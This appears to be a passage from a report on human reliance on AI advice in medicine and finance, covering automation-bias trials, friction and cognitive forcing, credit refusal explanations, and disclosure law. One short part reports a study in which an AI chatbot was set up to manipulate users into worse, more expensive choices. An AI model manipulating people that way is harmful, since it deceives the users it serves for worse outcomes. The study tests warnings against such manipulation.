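Asking users for their own judgment first also shows whether they disagree with the model. Researchers call this sequence of first answer, advice and final answer a judge-advisor system. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) explains that researchers can calculate how far people relied on the advice by comparing their first and final answers. If software records only the final answer, nobody can tell whether a doctor followed the model or had already reached the same conclusion.

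Disagreement between a doctor and a model marks the cases where a mistake is likely. Suppose the doctor is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases, the model is right in 85%, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 68% of cases and both are wrong in 3%, so they disagree in the other 29%. They are right in 96% of the cases where they agree. The model is right in 17 out of every 29 disagreements, or 59%, which is too close to even for the doctor to simply defer to it.

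People handle these disagreements badly. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis, colonoscopy and the detection of fake videos. People switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right and their first answer was wrong, and they kept their own answer 80% of the time when the reverse was true. In the example above, a doctor with these habits would score about 83%, better than she would alone but worse than the model.

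Berger and colleagues propose having one person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. In simulations using judgments that people had made without AI, this method beat giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The second person had to decide between 22% and 49% of cases. A hospital could have junior doctors make the first judgment and use senior doctors only for disagreements.

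The comparison somewhat favors the new arrangement, because it adds a second person to the hard cases as well as keeping the judgments independent. On the cases where the AI was wrong, the arrangement did almost 12 points worse than ordinary advice. People and AI tend to find the same cases difficult, so the second person often repeated the AI's mistake. The arrangement still did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. A hospital that fears one kind of error much more than another should therefore check that error separately before adopting the arrangement.

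If software records a user's first answer, it can also ask why she changed it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed a classification, they cited an overlooked finding and greater trust in the AI about equally often. When they changed only their confidence, they mainly cited greater trust in the AI. A hospital would want to encourage users to re-examine the image and discourage them from becoming more confident without doing so.

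Patients may also prefer doctors to judge first. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found that people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor in a written scenario looked at its output only after making her own assessment. Their willingness to follow the doctor's advice changed much less.

### When physicians receive wrong advice

A team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences tested how much wrong advice harms physicians' diagnostic reasoning when they are free to ignore it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation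 for each case alongside ordinary references. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Physicians who received the flawed recommendations had an average diagnostic score of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). They were also 18.3 points less likely to rank the correct diagnosis first. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the whole loss fell on the three altered cases, and only on physicians who looked at the recommendations, those physicians scored about 40 points lower on those cases.

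One objection is that the trial shows the effect of bad information rather than automation bias. A misprinted textbook would also lower physicians' scores, even if they read it with their usual care, so we can't tell from the scores whether they checked the recommendations too little. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so the 14-point difference combines the harm of wrong advice with the lost benefit of correct advice.

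The objection is sound, but the practical warning remains, because neither training nor the freedom to ignore the model prevented a large loss. The objection matters more when choosing a remedy. If the physicians could not have spotted the errors, the hospital needs a more accurate model or a second source of information. If they could have spotted them but did not look, changing the order of work might be enough.

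### A warning beside the recommendation

The same group then tested a *nudge*, a change in presentation that steers people without restricting what they can do. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave six cases to 72 physicians trained in using AI. The physicians could again choose whether to consult the recommendations, which this time came from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had deliberately put serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

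The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, then an accuracy rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. The rating was the average confidence of three language models from different families. According to Syfrah (2026), a site that republishes trial registrations, red meant that this average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant that it was at or above that level but below 100%, and green, which still came with a caution, meant 100%.

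Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be anything from slight to substantial. The trial does not establish how much time the nudge takes, because its two registered outcomes were the overall score and the accuracy of the top diagnosis. Reading a number and a colour probably takes a few seconds, but a doctor who sees a red light may spend several minutes looking things up.

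The nudge gave the physicians new evidence and a reason to be careful. The evidence about each case came from the three other models, since ChatGPT's general accuracy was the same throughout. The trial tested both cues together, so it cannot separate their effects. It may also overstate how well the lights would work in a clinic, because other models can readily detect an error that a researcher has inserted into a sound recommendation but may share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself. A hospital should measure how often its lights are red when the model itself makes a mistake, and how often they are red when it is right.

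### Whether the doctor or the model should go first

A trial co-authored by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, compared the two orders. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases to complete in an hour. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to analyse each case independently and then compare its analysis with the doctor's. It listed points of agreement and disagreement, criticised each diagnosis and invited discussion.

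One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group first answered using ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise those answers.

| | Model first | Doctor first |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 10 min 31 s | 11 min 28 s |
| Sampled cases where the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses | 3% | 48% |

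Both groups scored higher than the 75% that the doctor-first group had scored before seeing the AI. The three-point difference between the groups could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was designed to detect only differences of ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which affect the patient most directly, the model-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

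The AI alone averaged 87%, so moving towards its answers would usually have helped. The trial did not plant errors, so it cannot show which order protects doctors better when the model is wrong. In the doctor-first group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after the doctors saw the AI's response, and rose in 36%.

The last row of the table suggests that the model can also anchor on the doctor's answer. When GPT-4 had already seen the doctor's diagnoses, its own list was much more likely to include them all, despite instructions to disregard them. An AI that has seen the doctor's answer is therefore a poor source of independent opinion, and its agreement may falsely reassure her. Software can avoid this by sending the model only the case, storing its answer, and showing it to the doctor only after she has recorded her own. The software can then prompt the model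 to criticise both answers.

It is unclear whether the criticism itself helped, because both groups had access to it and the system failed to display the joint analysis in 10% of doctor-first cases. Everett and colleagues credit their design with the improvement over ordinary references, because an earlier trial with the same cases found no significant benefit from the standard version of GPT-4. But 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one, so greater experience may explain part of the improvement.

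### Comparing a scan with confirmed examples

Another way to encourage checking is to give doctors images to compare with their patient's. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, showed an AI's diagnosis of a chest X-ray beside four images in which physicians had confirmed that diagnosis. The first factor in the name is the AI retrieving suitable images, and the second is the doctor judging whether they match her patient's X-ray.

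The researchers tested this with 69 physicians, including 25 radiologists. Each diagnosed 12 X-rays, three with each display, choosing from 14 options. The AI was right on two-thirds of the images.

| Display | Physicians' accuracy when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and confirmed examples | 69% | 27% |

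Solomon and colleagues say the examples gave the highest overall accuracy, about 70%, but that figure covers only images the AI got right. Across all images, the physicians' accuracy works out at about 55% with examples, 52% with the diagnosis alone and 38% without AI. The confidence intervals for the first two overlap heavily, and the examples did not improve accuracy when the AI was wrong.

The design may explain why, because the examples support the AI's answer even when it is wrong, as do the matching customers that ProtoDash shows a loan officer. If the AI wrongly diagnoses a collapsed lung, the doctor sees four images of collapsed lungs and none of the patient's real condition, which might resemble the scan more closely. A fairer comparison would include confirmed images of the second most likely diagnosis and of a normal chest. The experiment is also weak evidence against the idea.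 Each physician saw on average only one wrong diagnosis with each display, and the X-rays that the AI got wrong were also hard for physicians working without AI.

### Forcing people to think

*Cognitive forcing* goes further by making people do something that interrupts a quick, habitual decision. Medicine and aviation already used checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and rules that require someone to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice. They argued that better explanations do little for people who are not motivated to analyse them, and their forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

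Later experiments have been less encouraging. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned their choices by chatting with an AI that tried to manipulate them, for example by recommending a worse and more expensive hotel. Without a warning, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A simple warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When people had to write a reply to the same warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from the rate without a warning. The paper also cites a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which cognitive forcing failed to correct the influence of biased AI on decisions about mental health emergencies.

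*AI Watchdog* had about 30 people per group, and its two warning groups did not differ significantly, so it cannot show that writing a reply cancelled the benefit of the warning. But it gives an institution no reason to add a compulsory text box, where a busy doctor can type "agree" without looking at the scan again.

A trial of ordinary alerts suggests that interruptions in a working clinic can take up physicians' attention without changing much. *Effect of Electronic Behavioral Nudges on Low-Value Preoperative Testing* (Sarkisian, Villaflores and colleagues, 2026) describes alerts that interrupted physicians who ordered routine tests before cataract surgery. Earlier trials had shown that these tests had no benefit. The share of visits with a test order fell from 83% to 79% among physicians who could receive alerts and from 84% to 82% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance.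 Physicians cancelled only 16% of orders after seeing an alert, though some may have had good reasons to continue.

### Where friction is worth its price

Every step that slows users down has drawbacks. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the doctor-first order took 92 seconds longer per case once the researchers excluded participants who had not followed the instructions. That would add 46 minutes a day for a doctor who sees 30 patients. Such steps also make people reject some correct predictions.

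Let $a$ be the model's accuracy. Suppose that friction raises the share of wrong predictions that users reject by $e$ and the share of right predictions that they reject by $r$. If accepting a wrong prediction costs $H$, rejecting a right one costs $B$ and the extra time costs $t$ per case, friction is worthwhile when

$$(1-a)\,e\,H > a\,r\,B + t.$$

Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and both kinds of error are equally harmful. If friction makes users reject an extra 12% of the 100 wrong predictions and an extra 1% of the 900 right ones, it prevents 12 errors and causes 9. If it adds one minute per case, the institution spends almost 17 hours to gain three correct decisions.

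Suppose that 100 of those cases are difficult ones, on which the model is right only 60 times. Adding friction only to these cases prevents 4.8 errors and causes 0.6, a gain of 4.2 correct decisions, and takes 100 minutes. On the other 900 cases, friction causes more errors than it prevents. This is why requiring confirmation on every case can lead to more errors than never requiring it. These shares are invented, and an institution should measure its own.

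An institution should require a first judgment or a second opinion where a wrong decision would be costly or hard to reverse, or where there is a specific sign that the prediction may be wrong. Such signs include a disagreement between the user and the model, a probability near the threshold, and an important input that is missing or out of date. The user must also have a way to check the case, because extra time does not help someone who has nothing further to examine.

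A surgeon deciding whether to remove an organ should record her own view before seeing the prediction, because the operation is irreversible and she usually has time. A doctor who receives a sepsis alert should see it immediately, because delay is dangerous. She can start a treatment that is easy to stop, then check the diagnosis while she waits for test results. For a routine scan or a small loan, the software can show the prediction first and add a step only when one of the warning signs appears.

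When an institution asks for a first judgment, it should make recording one quick. A loan officer could click "approve", "refuse" or "unsure" before the score appears. If her answer matches the model's, she moves on. If it doesn't, the file goes to a second officer who has seen neither answer. The lender then spends an extra half-hour on the disputed loan instead of requiring a written justification for every file. After launch, the lender should monitor whether regular first judgments also preserve officers' skill.

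## Explaining predictions to borrowers and investors

Most borrowers and private investors have no training in judging a financial model and no second officer to check its prediction for them. A good explanation helps them use what they know about their own affairs.

### How a lender chooses the reasons for a refusal

An American lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes phrases from the official sample form, such as "length of employment" and "unable to verify income". A model returns only a number, so the lender needs a way to turn it into such phrases. Nair and colleagues at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed one in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*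 (2022).

1. Group related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as "credit history".
2. Choose the profile of someone the lender would approve.
3. Calculate how much each factor raises the applicant's predicted risk above that profile's, averaging over every order of swaps as SHAP does.
4. Give the factors with the largest increases as the reasons.

The result depends heavily on the profile chosen in step 2. The official American guidance requires no particular method but gives two examples. A lender can compare the applicant with the average of people who only just passed or of everyone who applied (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*).

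The refused applicant from the earlier example spends 40% of her income on debt payments and has missed two payments. The table shows how much each factor adds to her log-odds of default, compared with the average in each of three groups. These averages are invented.

| Comparison group | Average debt ratio | Average missed payments | Added by her debt | Added by her missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
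| All applicants | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Applicants who only just passed | 0.36 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Applicants who only just passed despite two missed payments | 0.19 | 2 | 0.63 | 0 |

People who missed two payments and still got a loan must have had little debt. Comparing them with a rejected applicant who also missed two payments therefore leaves debt as the only reason for the rejection.

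Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how often the main reason for a refusal changes with the comparison group, using simulated credit files for which they knew the true risk. They compared each refused applicant first with 50 random people who had only just passed, then with the 50 people in that narrow passing range who most resembled the applicant. The main reason changed for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7%, so the comparison group mattered more than the model's errors. Real credit files may give different percentages.

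Sudjianto and Burakov compared one simulated applicant with a random group and with a group of similar applicants, and the main reason for his prediction changed. He had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of his credit limit. The random group also used 53% on average, so his card use contributed almost nothing and delinquency was the main reason. Everyone in the similar group had missed payments too, but they used only 27% of their limits, so card use became the main reason. The researchers chose this case because the change was unusually large. Against the random group, his second-largest reason was the age of his credit file, although his oldest account was more than 24 years old. That reason would be accurate, because the simulation was built so that a long history added risk for people who used much of their credit, but he would probably think it was a mistake.

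Shanklin and colleagues argue for comparing the applicant with people close to the cut-off, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused her instead of approving her. Nair and colleagues' illustration uses a much stronger profile, which would also count differences she does not need to close. The need to explain the refusal does not determine whether the people near the cut-off should resemble her. Comparing her with similar people tends to identify something she can change, but it can also hide the missed payments, which she most needs to see if they are not hers. A lender should therefore take its reasons from the broader group near the cut-off and work out its advice separately.

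Averaging over orders can also hide a reason when two factors matter only in combination. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card use together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. If the card balance were wrong, correcting it would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice, but the applicant would have no reason to check it.

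Ranking factors by how much correcting each one would change the prediction fails in a different case. If a model adds a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would be listed as a reason. A lender can avoid both problems by showing the applicant all the main inputs to check, including those not listed as reasons.

### A notice for the refused applicant

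The lender could write to her as follows.

> We have not approved your loan application. The main reasons are that your credit file shows two recent missed payments and debt payments of $2,000 a month, which is 40% of the $5,000 monthly income you gave in your application. Applicants we only just approved had, on average, missed one payment and spent 36% of their income on debt. If any of the figures we used for you is wrong, please call us, and a loan officer will correct it and reconsider your application. We would have approved this loan if your debt payments had been $980 a month or less. When one of the missed payments is too old to count, $1,800 a month would be low enough under our present rules, which may change before you apply again.

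This draft gives her more detail than American law requires, since Shanklin and colleagues note that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A real notice would also need other items, such as the credit score if the lender used one. The Federal Reserve Board added the score to its model notices. If a language model words the notice, the lender's software should supply the reasons, because language models guessed them poorly in tests by Geng and colleagues.

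The reasons in the first paragraph of the notice are accurate even if someone else missed the payments, because the model did count them against her. If neither missed payment is hers, correcting the file gets her the loan. If only one is a mistake, her risk is still above the cut-off. The officer should then tell her that the correction has raised the debt payments she can afford from $980 to $1,800 a month. Otherwise, she might win her challenge without learning that she is now $200 a month from approval.

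*Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) lists three purposes of a counterfactual explanation: to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time. The same explanation may not serve all three. "We would have approved this loan if your debt payments had been $980" gives a borrower a target, but it would not lead her to check whether her record of missed payments is accurate. The paper also suggests that counterfactuals could expose discrimination if sensitive features such as gender appeared in them often. A single borrower cannot see how often these features appear, so the lender or its regulator has to look for them across many refusals.

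*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) points out that a counterfactual gives people a target but not a way to reach it. For example, if the applicant sold her car to pay off its loan and worked fewer hours as a result, her income would fall along with her debt payments, and she might miss the target. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that advice based on a counterfactual also assumes the lender will still be using the same model when she reapplies. A lender could make its advice more dependable by honouring the stated target for six months, provided nothing else in the application has worsened.

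Borrowers may also read more into the advice than it supports. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) warns that natural readings of a counterfactual, such as the assumption that similar applicants should make similar changes, can be false for a complex model. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, for example, someone whose oldest account was a year old and who had no serious delinquency had the lowest risk when they used about 38% of their credit limit. Cutting card use from 35% to 10% would have raised their risk, although the same change would help someone with an older file. Before sending advice, a lender should test the suggested change and larger changes in the same direction on the model.

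### Whether borrowers can spot a mistake

The largest experiment on this question comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, asked 8,860 British adults to imagine that they were five different people applying for credit. For each one, participants saw the applicant's profile, the decision and an explanation, then accepted or challenged the decision. They earned money for correct answers. An approval and one of the refusals were correct. The other three refusals were wrong because:

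- the algorithm had recorded a debt-collection account that the applicant did not have;
- it had considered only the applicant's debt-collection accounts and ignored an income of £180,000 and low card use;
- it had failed to consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of explanation. The table shows how many people challenged each wrong refusal and how many felt confident they could challenge a wrong decision.

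| Explanation | False record | Reliance on one fact | Relevant facts ignored | Felt confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the data available, with sources and past applicants' averages | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| Only the facts used, with their importance and direction | 94% | 71% | 40% | 78% |
| The facts used, with importance, direction, sources and averages | 95% | 71% | 36% | 76% |
| The same, plus the exact decision rule | 93% | 59% | 31% | 76% |

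People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident but caught fewer of its mistakes. When people also saw the exact rule, the share who challenged the refusal based on one fact fell by 12 percentage points. Belton and colleagues suggest that these people checked whether the algorithm had followed the rule, not whether the rule was good. About 94% of people in every group accepted the correct refusal, so those who saw all the data were not simply more suspicious.

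Participants could easily find the false record because the true profile was on the same screen. A real borrower has to check a notice against her memory or her bank statements, though she knows her own affairs better than participants knew an imaginary applicant's. The other two refusals were wrong only in that the researchers' model predicted the applicant would keep up with payments, so a participant who thought a debt-collection account justified a refusal was not being careless. Every group also received an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the four explanations was better than none.

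The results still suggest a weakness in ordinary refusal notices, which list only what counted against the applicant. A borrower cannot tell from such a notice that the lender ignored her savings. The lender could add a short list of the other information it held and where it came from, and ask her whether anything important is missing. It should test the list with borrowers, because a long one could make a false record harder to find.

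There is less evidence on whether borrowers can use counterfactuals. In Cau and Spano's experiment, described earlier, counterfactuals improved people's decisions about other people's loan requests. Cau and Spano did not test whether someone refused a loan would understand the target, believe it and reach it.

Borrowers can also misunderstand an approval when the prediction determines the interest rate. In another online experiment by the FCA, participants poorly understood the annual percentage rate (APR), the yearly cost of a loan as a percentage. Many assumed a low APR meant a low total cost. But $10,000 borrowed at 8% and repaid monthly over five years costs about $2,170 in interest, while the same amount at 10% over two years costs about $1,070. A lender that sets the rate from a predicted risk should therefore show the total cost and monthly payment beside the APR.

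### When a banker stands behind the advice

Private investors often receive a recommendation instead of a decision, and they can ignore it. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investors follow an AI's advice more readily when a banker has worked on it. The experiment took place in 2021 at two branches of a large German savings bank that was considering offering its customers investments in personal loans.

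The researchers trained a model to predict loan defaults, and it was 73% accurate on loans not used in training. Twenty-seven bankers judged ten loans each, before and after seeing the model's risk rating, and earned money for correct recommendations. Their final recommendations matched the model's 70% of the time and were, on average, three percentage points less accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reported figures are compatible with anything from about eight points worse to two points better, so the bankers did not clearly make the advice less accurate, but they did not improve it either.

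Next, 130 customers had €100 to invest in each of ten loans and could revise their initial decisions after receiving advice. The researchers randomly assigned them to advice from the AI alone, from a banker working with AI, or from the same banker with no mention of AI. The AI and the banker each gave the right recommendation for seven of the ten loans. After adjustment for differences in the advice and the customers, those who had a banker working with AI followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often than those who had only the AI. On the four loans where the AI and the banker gave identical advice, customers' final decisions matched it 79% of the time with the banker and 68% without.

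The banker's involvement raised agreement with the advice by 21 points for riskier loans and by 9 points for less risky ones, but only the first increase was statistically significant. Judging by the standard errors, the difference between the two increases could be due to chance, so the evidence that a banker matters more for riskier loans is weaker than the evidence that a banker matters at all.

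Customers with the banker also earned more, and Yang and colleagues put the average increase at about 45%. This figure comes from the logarithm of the payoff, which gives great weight to avoiding near-total losses, so it does not mean that customers earned 45% more euros. The advice also had an advantage over a single banker's, because customers saw the recommendation that the bankers had given most often for each loan, although the researchers told them it came from one banker.

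### Whether the banker was evidence of quality

The bankers had not made the advice more accurate, so an investor who followed it more because they thought a banker had improved it would have been mistaken. Customers do not seem to have been relying on the combination of banker and AI either, since they followed the advice at least as often when they believed it came from a banker alone.

In an online experiment by Yang and colleagues, 87 people received identical advice and learned that its source was right about 70% of the time. They followed it about seven percentage points more often when a banker was involved. A belief that bankers were better than AI probably doesn't explain this difference, because before receiving any advice, participants had expected the AI to be right about 70% of the time and a banker to be right less often. Adjusting for these expectations barely changed the result.

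Reassurance is a better explanation than a belief that the advice was more accurate. Among people who were unsure of their own decisions, a banker's involvement increased emotional trust, which includes feeling comfortable relying on the adviser, but did not have the same effect on trust in the adviser's competence. Those with more emotional trust followed the advice more. However, participants reported their trust after making their final decisions, so some may have reported more because they had already followed the advice. The experiment gives good evidence that a belief in better accuracy was not the cause, and weaker evidence that emotional trust was.

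Reassurance helped these customers because the advice was usually right. Yang and colleagues warn that reassurance could also lead people to follow bad advice. A bank could exploit this by having a banker approve every recommendation without reading it, and customers would be unable to tell. If a bank mentions a banker's involvement, it should say what the banker did and how well such advice has performed: "Our adviser reviewed this loan and raised its risk rating from moderate to high. Reviewed recommendations have been right for 7 loans in 10, the same as for the software alone." This wording is untested and might reassure investors less, but it would give them a better reason for any trust they still had.

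### Showing gains, losses and fees

Investment software often shows a predicted profit, which seems more useful than a risk rating because profit is what investors care about. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of showing predicted outcomes in a pilot with 121 members of the public. Participants decided whether to fund 12 loans, with advice from an AI that was right about eight of them. Some saw only the recommendation, some also saw how important each input was to the model, and others saw the predicted profit or loss from each choice.

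People who saw predicted profits followed the AI more, especially when it was wrong, and tended to be worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones. The dollar figure probably looked like a separate reason to agree, although it came from the same model as the recommendation and shared its mistakes. The comparison with input importance scores is less informative, because those scores described the whole model and were the same for every loan. The results are preliminary, but they are a reason to avoid showing a single profit figure.

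A better display would show how the result could vary. Suppose an investor puts €100 into each of 100 one-year loans. Each loan returns €112 if the borrower repays and €40 if she defaults, and the platform charges €1 per loan. The model predicts that 8% will default.

| Loans that default | Investor's result after fees |
|---|---|
| 3 | Gain of €884 |
| 8 (the prediction) | Gain of €524 |
| 13 | Gain of €164 |
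| 20 | Loss of €340 |

If the defaults were independent, between 3 and 13 loans would default about 96% of the time. An investor who saw only this range would underestimate the risk of a loss, because a recession can make many borrowers default together. The display should therefore include a bad-year scenario and show that the investor loses money if 16 or more loans default. It should also show fees in euros. The €100 charge is only 1% of a €10,000 investment, but it takes about a sixth of the expected gain.

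Showing counts of loans also avoids some of the problems with intervals, which even the nurses and shift planners in Rollwagen and colleagues' study often misread. A platform should check that investors can use the display to answer a practical question, such as how many defaults would wipe out their gain.

### Asking a general chatbot

Borrowers and investors can also take these questions to a general chatbot. The FCA's *Money Talks* (2025) draws lessons from two trials of language models for consumer guidance. It notes that the time it takes to find financial information can put people off looking, even when not looking costs them money. A chatbot removes much of this obstacle by answering at once.

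Without the lender's calculation, a chatbot can only guess why the applicant did not get the loan. If she pastes in the notice above, the chatbot has her figures and targets and can help her plan repayments or draft a challenge. A lender can make this safer by giving the inputs, their sources and the conditions for approval in plain text.

An investor also has to describe her circumstances. Like the people who described symptoms in Bean and colleagues' experiment, she may leave out important facts, such as an expensive debt or a house purchase planned for next year. A chatbot should ask when she will need the money and how much she can afford to lose before it discusses any product. None of the experiments on loans and bankers involved a conversation, so they do not show whether people would answer such questions fully. A firm that offers a chatbot should therefore test it with customers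 who have real decisions to make, and check what they choose as well as what they say they understood.

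## Finding out what the law requires to be shown

A notice or display that works well for users may still leave out something the law requires. The rules changed substantially in 2025 and 2026, so older summaries can be out of date. An institution also has to check whether the text it is reading is binding. Statutes and adopted regulations are binding. Guidance describes how an agency reads the law and plans to enforce it, and a proposal has no force unless the agency or legislature adopts it.

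The table shows the law as of 5 December 2026. Two of the laws are European. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act sets duties for AI systems according to their risk.

| Who receives the information | Law | What they should receive | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional user | US exemption for decision-support software | The basis of each recommendation, if the vendor wants the exemption | In force |
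| Professional user | US certification rules for health records | A description of each predictive tool | In force until 28 December 2026 |
| Professional user | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Instructions and the means to oversee the system | Adopted, but not yet applicable |
| Decision subject | US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Specific reasons for a refusal | In force |
| Decision subject | GDPR | Meaningful information about an automated decision | In force |
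| Decision subject | AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and of the decision | Formally applicable, but probably without effect yet |
| Regulator | AI Act | Technical documentation and logs | Adopted, but mostly not yet applicable |

### When a clinician must be able to review the basis

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 statute exempts some programs that advise health professionals. A program that analyses medical images cannot qualify for the exemption, so software that marks fractures on X-rays is a device however clear its explanations are. A program that works from a patient's records can qualify if it meets several conditions. One condition, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that the maker intends professionals to be able to "independently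 review the basis" for the program's recommendations and not to rely primarily on them.

This requirement to explain applies only to vendors that want to avoid regulation under the rules for devices. A vendor that prefers not to display its reasons can accept those rules instead.

The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January and is not binding. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* adds that the software should give healthcare professionals relevant facts about the individual patient and point out what is unknown.

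Software previously had to offer a list of options to qualify for the exemption, but Hooper Lundy, another law firm, reports that the FDA will now tolerate a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment followed wrong diagnoses more often when they saw a list, even though the old policy was based on the assumption that a list leaves the professional freer to judge.

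An urgent alert is less likely to qualify, because a doctor with minutes to act may not have time to review it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA now considers urgency when deciding whether independent review is possible, but has not defined which decisions are "time critical". The FDA will also consider how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review. It will therefore probably treat a sepsis alert as a device.

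The exemption does not cover device software intended for patients or caregivers. The FDA states that its existing digital health policies continue to apply to such software, so an app that advises a patient on treatment does not become exempt by showing its reasons.

A display can meet the review condition and still mislead. Suppose a program recommends a lower dose of a drug because a test showed that a patient's kidneys were working poorly. The screen lists the validation study, the inputs and the kidney result, but not that the result is three weeks old. The patient's kidneys have since improved, so a doctor who reviews the basis and accepts the recommendation gives too little of the drug. The condition concerns what the maker intends doctors to be able to do, so it does not guarantee that they will check or that checking will reveal the error. A vendor can reduce the risk by showing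 the date of every input, since an out-of-date result is one of the unknowns that a doctor needs to see.

### What health-record vendors must disclose

A different American agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies the software that holds patients' records. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but Medicare pays more to providers who use certified software, and almost every hospital has it.

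In 2024, ONC adopted a rule known as HTI-1 that covered predictive tools in this software. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that vendors did not have to supply such tools, but those that did had to give users enough information to judge whether the tools were fair, valid and safe. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the required information, which included: who developed and funded the tool, its output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, descriptions of the training and test data, and whether the tool used certain demographic data. People in the industry often call this list a *model card*. Vendors had to provide it by 31 December 2024.

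ONC has now repealed the requirement. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the repealing rule, HTI-5, appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. The HTI-1 duties formally remain in force until then, for about three more weeks. HTI-5 removes all the required items of information and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* confirms that the repeal is final. A hospital should not rely on summaries of the December 2025 proposal, because the proposal would have removed far more of the other certification criteria.

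After 28 December, a hospital that wants a model card will have to secure it through its contract with the vendor. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises developers to check what customer contracts, FDA rules and anti-discrimination law still require of them. Large hospitals may be able to insist on a model card, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever its vendor offers.

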